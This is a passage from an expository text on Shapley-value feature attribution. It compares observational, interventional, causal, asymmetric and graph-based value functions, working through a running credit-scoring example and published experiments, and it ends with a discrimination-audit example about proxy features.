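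Respecting correlations can also make correlated features look less important. One of Hooker and Mentch's remedies is to replace a feature's value only with values that are plausible given all the other features. In a linear model, this multiplies the feature's importance by the share of its variance that the other features don't explain. With two normal features and the correlation of 0.8 from the credit example, 36 per cent of the importance remains, and two near-duplicates could both look useless. Shapley's formula reduces this effect because it also counts what a feature adds when its near-duplicate is unknown.

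### Predicting from partial information

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, derive the observational rule from the laws of probability. A classifier estimates the probability of an outcome $y$ given all the features. It is natural to read $v(S)$ as the probability of the same outcome given only the features in $S$, and then there is no freedom left in choosing it:

$$p(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\;p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S).$$

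Replacing $p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})$ with the model's output gives the observational value function. Covert and colleagues prove that no other rule agrees with both the model and the distribution of the data. They prove the same for models that predict a number.

In the credit example, the clerk who could see only the missed payments needed this kind of prediction, and only the observational rule gave it.

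The interventional rule is consistent with an imaginary population in which the features are independent, and a fixed baseline is consistent with an imaginary one in which everyone has the baseline's values. TreeSHAP's path-dependent rule is not consistent with any population.

The theorem depends on reading $v(S)$ as a prediction of the outcome, a reading Janzing and colleagues would reject. Covert and colleagues accept that another rule may suit users who care about the model's mechanism, because the observational rule can credit features the model ignores. Their proof shows only that the interventional rule's values are not predictions from partial information, not that the rule is wrong.

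They also connect the observational rule to information theory. For this, the quantity to divide is the model's performance over the whole dataset instead of a single prediction. The measure of performance is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Let $v(S)$ be minus the average log loss when only the features in $S$ are known. If the model is optimal, meaning that its probabilities are the true ones, then

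$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]=I(Y;X_S)-H(Y).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the outcome, the uncertainty about it before any feature is known. $I(Y;X_S)$ is the mutual information, or how much knowing the features in $S$ reduces that uncertainty. $H(Y)$ is the same for every coalition, so it cancels when Shapley's formula subtracts one coalition's value from another's. The attributions therefore divide the information the features carry about the outcome.

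When the two features are always equal and the outcome equals both, either feature alone provides one bit of information about the outcome, and the two together still provide only one. The observational rule therefore gives each feature half a bit. If the model reads only the first feature, the interventional rule gives that feature the whole bit. When only the second feature is known, the interventional rule predicts 1/2 for everyone, even though the outcome always equals that feature.

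No trained model is optimal, and Covert and colleagues call the optimality assumption optimistic. A version of the formula holds without it if a random outcome drawn from the model's own probabilities replaces the real outcome $Y$. The attributions then measure information about the model's output, which may differ from information about the real outcome.

Frye and colleagues tested how well the connection with predictive power holds for an ordinary model. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs, and it was right for 82.2 per cent of test cases. They averaged its observational attributions over the data. Then they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used Shapley's formula to divide the forests' accuracy among the features. The two sets of numbers agreed, so in this case, at least,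 the observational attributions of a single model showed how much each feature helped to predict the outcome.

Covert and colleagues also find some support in psychology. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1982 that people who imagine how a bad event could have turned out differently tend to remove its surprising details, which makes the story more coherent. The observational rule likewise gives more weight to plausible alternatives. This support is modest because the finding describes how people tend to think without showing that it leads to good explanations.

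### Experiments with known answers

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, measured the error from ignoring correlations between features. They simulated features from known distributions, which let them compute the observational attributions almost exactly. They then compared those attributions with the output of Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm from Lundberg and Lee (2017), and with the output of several new methods that estimate the conditional distributions. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every new method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

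In another simulation, they used ten skewed features, chosen to resemble bank data, and a boosted decision tree model. They trained on 2,000 cases at a time and explained 1,000 predictions in total. The average error per attribution was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for TreeSHAP, 0.377 for a method that treats the features as jointly normal, and 0.199 for the best method.

These figures show how far Lundberg and Lee's algorithm can deviate from their definition, but they don't show that the observational rule is better. Aas and colleagues defined the true attribution as the observational one, so an interventional method could not score better when features were correlated. Janzing and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness but favored the interventional rule.

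Aas and colleagues also explained a real model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of a customer's balances and transactions over a year. They sorted the features into 12 groups and added up the attributions within each group, since attributions are easier to interpret for a group of correlated features than for each feature alone. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. Nobody knows the correct attribution here, but the explanation a bank gave this customer would depend on which method it used.

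Frye and colleagues' outlier-detection experiment is more persuasive, because its standard of correctness is independent of both value functions. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the outliers, which made up 1 per cent of the points, the first five features were close to one of these values and the other fifteen were close to the other. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give the five largest attributions to those first five features. The interventional attributions failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. The observational attributions failed far less often at every noise level.

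The interventional rule failed because it mixed points near 0 with points near 1, which created new outliers, so it was often comparing outliers with other outliers. The experiment was an easy test for the observational rule, however, because Frye and colleagues knew the true distribution and did not need to estimate it.

Frye and colleagues used another simulation to argue that interventional attributions also mislead when averaged over a dataset. Its two features could represent the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment. Patients with severe disease receive more treatment and die more often, but among equally sick patients, more treatment slightly lowers mortality. Frye and colleagues computed attributions for the probability the model gave each patient's actual outcome, then averaged them. The average for treatment was negative under the interventional rule, as if knowing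 the treatment made the model's predictions worse, and positive under the observational rule. The interventional rule also produced a large negative average on real data, with a neural network that predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from closely correlated weights and lengths.

This is a good reason to use the observational rule to measure a feature's predictive value. For a single patient, however, the rule can get the direction of a feature's effect wrong, as it did in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. It tends to count intensive treatment as raising the predicted risk of death, because such treatment is a sign of severe disease.

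### Estimating the conditional distributions

With $n$ features, the observational rule needs a different conditional distribution for each of $2^n-2$ coalitions, or 16,382 for 14 features. The obvious way to estimate a coalition's value is to average the model's output over the people in the data who match the applicant on the known features. Frye and colleagues could do this with the LSD data because every feature was yes-or-no, but exact matches hardly ever occur for amounts of money or body measurements.

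Suppose that every value of every feature in a dataset is unique. The only row that matches the applicant on any feature is then the applicant's own. The average over matching rows is the applicant's own prediction, so $v(S)=f(x)$ for every coalition except the empty one, whose value is the average prediction $\bar f$. In any order of the features, the first one gets the whole difference and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so

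$$\phi_i=\frac{f(x)-\bar f}{n}.$$

All features get equal attributions, whatever the model computes. In the credit example, where the score equals debt, this estimate gives 0.5 each to debt and missed payments, instead of the correct observational values of 0.6 and 0.4. If the lender added eight columns of random numbers to the data, all ten features would get 0.1. Collecting data on more applicants would not help, because their values would also be unique.

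A single column of unique values is enough to distort the attributions. Suppose the lender rounds debt and missed payments so that some applicants share the same values, but also lists an account number, which the model ignores and which is unrelated to everything else. Any coalition that contains the account number identifies the applicant and so has a value of 1. Shapley's formula then gives about 0.37 to debt, 0.27 to missed payments and 0.37 to the account number.

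Aas and colleagues avoid exact matching by giving each row a weight of $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the applicant on the known features and the analyst chooses $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is very small, only the closest row counts, and the problem with unique values returns. If it is very large, all rows count equally, and the result is the interventional average. Intermediate values are a compromise and work less well as the coalition grows, because few people are close to the applicant on many features at once. The best method in their ten-feature simulation used these weights when at most three features were known and assumed a normal distribution otherwise.

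Regression can estimate $v_{\text{obs}}(S)$ without modelling the features' distribution. The conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error, so a regression trained to minimize squared error when predicting the model's output from the features in $S$ estimates $v_{\text{obs}}(S)$. An analyst can train a separate regression for each coalition or a single one for all of them.

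*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares these approaches. For real data, where the exact answer is unknown, it measures the average squared gap between the model's full prediction and the estimated $v(S)$. Lower scores are better, but the lowest possible score is also unknown, so the scores only rank the methods. The table shows some of the results.

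| Method | Abalone | Red wine |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional average, ignoring correlations | 8.67 | 0.145 |
| Weighting similar rows | 1.54 | 0.088 |
| Assuming a joint normal distribution | 1.35 | 0.118 |
| Gaussian copula: normal dependence, but each feature keeps its own distribution | 1.22 | 0.107 |
| Neural network trained to fill in hidden features | 1.18 | 0.093 |
| Separate smooth regressions (projection pursuit) | 1.17 | 0.129 |
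| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.071 |
| One neural network for all coalitions | 1.17 | 0.130 |

No method was best for both datasets. Regressions did well when they had the same form as the model they were explaining, which was a projection pursuit regression for the abalone data and a random forest for the wine data. In simulations with normal data, the methods that assumed normality were usually the most accurate, but using a normal distribution worked less well when the data were skewed.

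Estimating the observational value function accurately can take a very long time. On census data with 14 features, the most accurate method, which trained separate boosted-tree models, took more than 35 days of processor time, compared with about 70 minutes for the interventional average. A bad estimate can also be less accurate than ignoring the correlations between features. A neural network based on Frye and colleagues' design scored 0.170 on the wine data and 0.085 on the census data (lower is better), while ignoring the correlations scored 0.145 and 0.041.

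The most recent benchmark, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduces the computation considerably by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples together with the new cases and makes its predictions in one pass, so it can handle a separate regression for each coalition without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most comparisons, especially for smooth models. For models that make abrupt jumps, tree-based regressions were slightly better but much slower. Methods that assumed a normal distribution were still the most accurate on simulated normal data. The benchmark goes through every coalition, which limits it to datasets with few features.

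Even a good method leaves some uncertainty about individual explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the observational estimate for 79 diabetes cases with eight features. The feature with the largest attribution differed between at least two runs in 10.1 per cent of the cases for one model and 12.7 per cent for another, though interventional estimates were even less stable. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that existing software for observational importances does not provide confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage. It develops such intervals for importance across a whole dataset. Users may not notice the uncertainty. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* found that observational attributions made analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

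### Compromises

Some researchers have tried to keep the interventional rule's focus on the model while reducing the influence of impossible inputs. *Threading the Needle* argues that interventional value functions respect the model but not the data, while observational ones produce attributions that violate natural axioms. One solution is to weight the model's output for each input by that input's probability, so that an impossible input, such as a pregnant man, has almost no influence. However, this weighting changes the total to be divided. The attributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which makes them harder to interpret.

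*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) instead discards implausible inputs. The analyst chooses a region $Z$ of plausible inputs, fills in the unknown features as the interventional rule does, and averages only over the results that fall inside $Z$:

$$v(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbf 1(X\in Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]}{P\bigl(X\in Z\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr)}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1(X\in Z)$ equals 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for the others, and $do$ here means only setting the model's inputs. The model's behaviour outside $Z$ has no effect on the attributions. The paper proves that, among the value functions with this robustness, this one is the closest to the interventional rule. It is also easier to compute than the observational rule, because the analyst only has to judge whether an input is plausible and doesn't need a separate distribution for every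 coalition.

In the credit example, the attributions depend heavily on which inputs count as plausible. Suppose that an input is plausible if debt and missed payments differ by at most one standard deviation. For the applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both, the rule now averages only over debts between 0 and 2 when missed payments are known, which gives an expected score of about 0.72 instead of 0. The attributions are 0.64 for debt and 0.36 for missed payments, close to the observational 0.6 and 0.4, although the model ignores missed payments. If the analyst allows a difference of two standard deviations, missed payments get only 0.14, and with no limit they get 0. The analyst's choice of how unusual an input may be therefore determines how much attribution an ignored feature receives.

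## The case for using a causal graph

Neither the interventional nor the observational value function takes account of whether missed payments cause debt or debt causes missed payments. This matters to an applicant who asks what led to a high risk score. Suppose each missed payment adds fees and interest to a borrower's debt. The missed payments then raised this applicant's score by raising the debt, even though the lender's model does not depend on them. The interventional value function gives them no credit for that. The observational value function gives them some, but it would give them just as much if missing a payment had no effect on debt. Several researchers have therefore developed attributions that use a causal graph of the features as well as the model and the data.

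### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues put the causal value function, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, into Shapley's formula and call the results causal Shapley values. If the features have no hidden common causes, the graph determines how the unknown features respond:

$$P(X_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S))=\prod_{j\in\bar S}P\bigl(X_j\mid X_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ stands for the parents of feature $j$, the features with an arrow pointing directly at it. To use the formula, an analyst goes through the unknown features from causes to effects and draws each one given its parents. Parents in $S$ have the applicant's values, and the other parents have the values already drawn. The analyst then runs the model, repeats the procedure many times and averages the outputs. Setting a feature this way changes its effects but not its causes.

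Three different graphs can produce exactly the data in the credit example, where debt and missed payments have a correlation of 0.8. The attributions again depend on a single coalition, the one in which only missed payments are known.

| Graph | Expected score after setting missed payments | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments raise debt, through fees and interest | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
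| Debt causes missed payments, because large instalments are hard to keep up with | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A job loss, which is not among the model's inputs, causes both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model, data and applicant are the same in every row, but the causal attributions match the observational ones with the first graph and the interventional ones with the other two.

Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct and an indirect part. Suppose feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, and let $R$ be the features that are still unknown afterwards. Define an intermediate quantity

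$$m=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},X_R)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Here $m$ is the average output when the model receives the applicant's value of $i$ but the features in $R$ keep the distribution they had before $i$ was set. The direct effect is $m-v(S)$, and the indirect effect is $v(S\cup\{i\})-m$, the further change when the features in $R$ respond to $i$. Shapley's formula then averages each effect over the feature orders.

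With the first graph, typing in the missed payments leaves the average score at 0, so their direct effect is 0. Letting debt change in response raises the average to 0.8, so their indirect effect is 0.8. If debt is already known, missed payments have neither effect, so their attribution of 0.4 is entirely indirect. Debt's attribution of 0.6 is entirely direct, because debt doesn't affect missed payments in this graph.

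Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington from the season, the weather and the long-term trend, and assumed that season affects weather but not the reverse. They compared a day in October 2012 with a day in December, both at about 13°C and both with a little over 6,000 predicted rentals. The interventional attributions gave most of the credit to temperature and were nearly the same for the two days, even though 13°C is cold for October and warm for December. The causal attributions gave credit to both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

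### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, changed the orders in which features arrive instead of the value function. They allow each order $\pi$ to have its own weight $w(\pi)$, where Shapley gave all orders the same weight:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\bigr].$$

The version that favours root causes uses only the orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. If missed payments raise debt, the only such order puts missed payments first, so they get 0.8 and debt gets the remaining 0.2. The second applicant has the same missed payments but only average debt. Missed payments again get 0.8, but debt gets −0.8 because missed payments like these would normally have led to higher debt.

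These attributions satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is the wrong requirement when one feature causes another. If the cause completely determines the effect, the two features carry the same information about the prediction, and symmetry requires splitting the credit evenly between them. An analyst who knows which feature is the cause may want to give it all of the credit.

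An analyst can also favour immediate causes by putting effects before their causes, which gives debt a credit of 1 and missed payments 0. Frye and colleagues use a variant of this for fairness audits. In the moving company's case, an auditor could put lifting ability before gender, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds once lifting ability is known.

Frye and colleagues kept the observational value function. When causes always come first, this usually does no harm, because a coalition never contains an effect without its causes, so learning the values of its features has the same consequences as setting them. Hidden common causes are the exception. If a job loss causes both debt and missed payments, and neither feature causes the other, both orders count. Debt and missed payments then get the observational attributions of 0.6 and 0.4, although preventing missed payments would not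 lower the score. Heskes and colleagues point out that combining the restricted orders with the causal value function corrects the attributions to 1 and 0.

An advantage of the method is that it can use even a small amount of causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from twelve census features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight, which include education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small attribution when all feature orders counted, but the largest of the twelve when these four features had to come first. It then accounted for about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy, because it predicts many of the later features.

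Without symmetry, a causal link with no strength can change the attributions. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If an analyst then adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the data stay the same, but the asymmetric attributions change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal ones stay at 1/4 each. Heskes and colleagues therefore see a case for asymmetric attributions when events have a clear order in time, and prefer symmetric ones when the analyst is less sure of the graph.

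### Crediting the arrows

Causal and asymmetric Shapley values both have trouble when a cause and its effect are both features. Suppose missed payments raise debt, and that setting missed payments to the applicant's value raises the expected score by 0.8, while setting debt to the applicant's value raises it by 1. The causal attributions are smaller than these effects, at 0.4 for missed payments and 0.6 for debt, because the two features are on the same causal path and their attributions must add up to 1. The asymmetric attributions give missed payments the full 0.8 but leave only 0.2 for debt.

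*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this conflict by giving credit to the arrows of the graph. The method compares the applicant with a reference person and treats each arrow as a channel that carries a new value from a cause to its effect. Until a channel opens, the effect is still computed from the reference person's value for that cause.

Suppose the reference person is average on everything. The applicant's debt of 1 consists of 0.8 from missed payments and 0.2 from other causes, which need their own node in the graph. The algorithm starts at missed payments and follows the arrows to the score. Debt and the score both rise to 0.8, so both arrows on this path get 0.8. The algorithm then starts at the other causes, which raise debt and the score by another 0.2, so both arrows on that path get 0.2. The algorithm averages over the orders in which it can follow the arrows,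 but in a linear model like this one, every order gives the same result.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Missed payments → debt | 0.8 |
| Other causes → debt | 0.2 |
| Debt → score | 1 |
| Missed payments → score | 0 |

The arrows into the score get the interventional attributions, 1 and 0. The arrows into debt get the asymmetric ones, except that the 0.2 now goes to the other causes of debt. Any line that separates the root causes from the score cuts arrows whose credits add up to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that has this property, satisfies versions of the linearity and dummy axioms, and gives an arrow the same credit wherever the line is drawn.

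Shapley Flow was tested on a model that predicts mortality from 18 measurements of people in a US nutrition survey. For one person, the attribution of age was 0.10 under the interventional rule, 0.16 under the asymmetric one and −0.26 under the observational one, as if age protected against death. The observational result arose partly because this person's serum magnesium suggested a higher age than their real age, so learning the real age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow showed both a direct effect of age on the prediction and an effect through blood pressure.

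Shapley Flow needs a more detailed graph than the other methods, and the details affect how credit is assigned. Wang and colleagues drew the nutrition graph themselves and call it an oversimplification. They added a "blood protein" node as a cause of serum protein and another protein measurement. The asymmetric attributions assigned all of serum protein's credit to this node, even though the model depends directly on serum protein.

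Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that Shapley Flow gives credit only to features with no causes in the graph and leaves out what a later feature contributes by itself. This is true of a graph that omits the other causes of debt, but Wang and colleagues included such causes for every feature in their experiments. Sun and colleagues' criticism of asymmetric attributions is more damaging. A cause that always arrives before its effects gets no credit for working in combination with them, which is why the first feature got 0 in the zero-strength arrow example. Their own method, DAG-SHAP, makes each arrow a player, so the direct arrow from a cause to the output can arrive after the arrow from its effect.

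### Estimating causal effects from data

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, extended causal Shapley values from predictions to real outcomes. Their do-Shapley values use

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

where $Y$ can be a model's output or something that happens in the world, such as whether a customer cancels a subscription. When $Y$ is the output of a model, the definition is the same as that of Heskes and colleagues. When $Y$ is a real outcome, nobody can type in new inputs and see what happens, so the analyst has to work out the effects of interventions from data that involved none.

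An effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the data are together enough to determine it. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of education and salary. Age affects both, so a plain comparison of people with different degrees would mix the effect of education with that of age. The remedy is to compare people of the same age and then average over ages:

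$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(E=e)]=\mathbb{E}_A\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid E=e,A]\bigr].$$

A lender who records job losses can separate their effect on debt from the effect of missed payments in the same way. But suppose missed payments raise debt, job losses raise both, and the lender doesn't record job losses. The correlation of 0.8 is then the sum of a causal effect and a part due to job losses, and the lender can't determine the size of each from the data. The causal effect could be 0, 0.3 or 0.8, among other values. The attribution of missed payments is half the causal effect, so for these values it would be 0, 0.15 or 0.4. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

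Do-Shapley values can sometimes be identified despite hidden common causes. Jung and colleagues prove that the values are identifiable if no hidden common cause, or chain of them, connects a variable to one of its direct effects. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) show in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that the values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable. With 20 features, an analyst has to check 20 effects instead of up to about a million coalitions, and can do so before training anything. If a check fails, the analyst needs further assumptions or another source of evidence, such as an instrumental variable, which influences a feature but affects the outcome only through that feature.

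Identifiable do-Shapley values still have to be estimated from data. Jung and colleagues propose three estimators for common types of graph. One reweights the data to imitate an experiment, one uses regressions, and one combines the two and remains accurate if either part is right. In simulations with three features, they compared the combined estimator's ranking with the true do-Shapley ranking. The rank correlation was between 0.8 and 1 for the three graphs tested. For observational attributions it was 0.52, −0.28 and −0.74, so for two of the graphs these attributions tended to rank the features in the wrong order.

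Using a separate formula for every coalition is impractical with many features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole system, which generates each variable from its parents and random noise. To simulate an intervention, they overwrite some variables and let the rest respond. In their tests on synthetic data, the models that fitted the data best also gave the most accurate attributions, and a linear model did badly. Unlike the combined estimator, this method has no protection against a misspecified part.

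Parafita and colleagues also save time by skipping redundant coalitions. If the known features block every path from a feature to the outcome, also setting that feature changes nothing. In the credit example, setting debt makes missed payments redundant. Witter and colleagues use the same idea to sort coalitions into groups that must have equal worth, then compute exact attributions by evaluating each group once. Depending on the graph, the number of groups ranges from about the number of features to the full number of coalitions. For many of the 156 real datasets they examined, it was well below the maximum. They had no true graphs for these datasets, so they learned graphs from the data and treated them as correct. The calculation is exact for a given graph, but they leave the consequences of a wrong graph to future work.

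### When the graph is uncertain

All of these methods depend on a graph that analysts seldom have. Heskes and colleagues themselves say that requiring a complete causal model is hardly realistic. In the credit example, reversing a single arrow, the one between missed payments and debt, changes the causal attributions by 78 per cent and the asymmetric ones by 137 per cent. These percentages give the size of the change relative to the size of the original attributions, a measure that *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses to test how attributions respond to changes in an assumed graph.

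Algorithms can learn parts of a graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm, which first finds the pairs of variables that are directly connected and then works out the directions of some arrows. The method estimates the strength of each arrow by regression and adjusts the Shapley values accordingly. But no such algorithm could settle the credit example from the two features alone, because debt and missed payments are jointly normal and their distribution is the same whichever one is the cause. Witter and colleagues' procedure also leaves some arrows without a direction at first, then assigns those directions greedily. In the credit example, an arbitrary choice of direction would decide whether missed payments get 0.4 or nothing.

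Heskes and colleagues reply that a partial order is enough. The analyst sorts the features into ordered groups, such as season first and weather second, and doesn't draw arrows within a group. For each group, the analyst only has to say whether its features are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature doesn't change the others in its group if they share a common cause, but if they influence one another, the others change as the observational rule predicts. This makes the method much easier to use, but it still assumes that no hidden cause affects features in different groups. In the credit example, the analyst also still faces the hard question of whether to assume a common cause, which gives missed payments an attribution of 0, or mutual influence, which gives them 0.4.

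Wang and colleagues go further, replying that methods without a graph also rely on causal assumptions, but unstated ones. Heskes and colleagues' results support this. If all the features belong to one group with a common cause, the causal Shapley values equal the interventional ones, and if the features all influence one another, the causal values equal the observational ones. So anyone who reads interventional attributions as the effects of changing things in the world has in effect assumed that no feature affects any other. The argument doesn't apply to Janzing and colleagues, who use the interventional rule only to describe the model and so need no assumptions about the world.

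Some fields have reliable partial graphs. Biologists know many of the transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, and many of the genes that each one regulates. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge in models with too many genes for causal Shapley values. It adapts integrated gradients so that each feature on the path from the baseline responds to its causes, which gives a transcription factor credit for its effects through other genes. On synthetic data with a known graph, the method ranked features by causal effect as accurately as causal Shapley values did, in minutes instead of hours. An imperfect graph can also be better than none. On real data from cells exposed to interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defences, the method had only an approximate graph but still ranked the transcription factors behind the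 response higher than methods without a graph did.

A lender has no comparable body of knowledge about debt and missed payments, so it should compute the attributions for every graph that seems plausible and report how far they differ. In the credit example, the causal attribution of missed payments would range from 0 to 0.4. An applicant would learn that the attribution depends on which graph is correct, and that the lender doesn't know which one is.

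### A correct graph and a misleading answer

Even with the right causal graph of the features, explaining a model's prediction is not the same as explaining the outcome. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose rises by 0.4 units for each gram of carbohydrate and by 40 units if the patient has diabetes, with some random variation. A good model has to subtract the effect of breakfast from the glucose reading, so for a given reading, a larger breakfast lowers the predicted risk, even though breakfast neither causes diabetes nor protects against it.

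With the numbers Martin and Haufe chose, the best possible model has log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of diabetes divided by the probability of no diabetes) that rise by 0.4 for each unit of glucose and fall by 0.16 for each gram of carbohydrate. Suppose a patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, 40 more than average. If carbohydrate is added first, its direct effect of −6.4 and its indirect effect through glucose of +6.4 add up to 0. If glucose is added first, carbohydrate contributes only its direct effect of −6.4. The causal Shapley value is the average of the two cases, −3.2, as if the breakfast had divided the odds of diabetes by about 25. The model is ideal and the graph of the features is correct, yet a patient could conclude from this number that a big breakfast prevents diabetes.

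Asymmetric Shapley values give carbohydrate 0 here because it comes before glucose in the only permitted order. Do-Shapley values for diabetes itself also give carbohydrate 0, but they give glucose 0 too, since raising someone's glucose before a test does not give them diabetes. That is correct about causes but useless to a doctor who wants to know which measurement indicates the disease. Martin and Haufe therefore propose a mixed rule that observes the feature under study and intervenes on all the others. Under this rule, high glucose counts as evidence of diabetes and carbohydrate gets 0.

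Do-Shapley values for a real outcome also describe what happens on average to people with the applicant's features, which may differ from what happened to the applicant. Suppose an applicant's loan costs the lender $5,000, while loans to people with the same features cost $2,000 on average. The features can account only for the difference between $2,000 and the overall average. Parafita and colleagues prove that the remaining $3,000 comes from random noise, if the noise is added to the outcome and no hidden cause affects both the outcome and the features.

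## The case for letting the purpose decide

A lender checking its own model and a biologist searching for disease genes want different things from an attribution. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, therefore argue that neither the interventional nor the observational value function is right in general. They call interventional attributions "true to the model", because only features that the model uses get credit. Observational attributions are "true to the data", because they spread credit over correlated features that carry the same information. On this view, the dispute over ignored features ends once someone says what the explanation is for. (Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, are among the authors.)

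### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues support their view with one study for each value function. For the credit study, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. To simulate applicants who act on their explanations, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set the features to their average values one at a time, starting from the top, for up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default, recorded after each step, fell much further when the applicants followed the interventional ranking.

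Suppose the credit model has a third feature, the number of recent loan applications, which is unrelated to the other two, and the score is debt plus 0.3 times this number. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on everything, the interventional attributions are 1 for debt, 0 for missed payments and 0.3 for loan applications. The observational ones are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the applicant can bring two features down to average, following the interventional ranking lowers the score by 1.3. Following the observational ranking lowers it by only 1, because the second change is to missed payments, which the model ignores.

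The interventional ranking was bound to win this contest. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly that feature's interventional attribution. No other ranking can lower the log-odds faster. Janzing and colleagues' experiment had the same flaw. The credit study does show that the observational ranking can cost applicants a lot, if they want a better score from this model and can change one feature without affecting the rest. (A better score need not mean that they are more likely to repay.)

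The gene study is a fairer test, because the correct answer doesn't depend on either value function. Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions, once with each value function. Both rankings beat a random one, which would include about four of the 40 genes in its first hundred places. At every cutoff, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

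The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. If a gene that affects the response has a correlation of 0.8 with a gene that doesn't, and the Lasso keeps only the second, the interventional rule gives the first no credit. The observational rule gives the first some credit, as it did with missed payments. But when the Lasso keeps the right gene, the observational rule also gives credit to correlated genes that don't affect the response, so its ranking is better suited to choosing genes for laboratory tests than to identifying causes.

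Chen and colleagues also replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features during training. Interventional attributions of this model found more of the 40 genes than those of the Lasso, and did about as well as the Lasso's observational attributions. Preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. This result weakens their own argument, because a biologist who wants credit spread over correlated genes can get it from either value function by choosing a suitable model.

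### Auditing a model for a proxy

Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this view separates a model from the setting in which people use it, which is especially unhelpful for judging the model's effects on real populations. A discrimination audit is a good test of this objection.

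Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to a protected group. Of these, 90 per cent live in a certain district, compared with 10 per cent of the other applicants. The model gives a risk score of 1 to people in the district and 0 to everyone else. Group membership is not one of the model's inputs, so an auditor has to add it to the list of features being explained. The table is for a member of the group who lives in the district.

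| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| group membership | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| district | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of group membership** | **0** | **0.2** |
| **Attribution of district** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The interventional Shapley value of zero shows that the model does not take group membership as an input. The auditor could have learned this from the list of inputs, since every model trained without that column gets the same value. The zero is not evidence that the groups fare equally. The average score is 0.9 in the protected group and 0.1 outside it.

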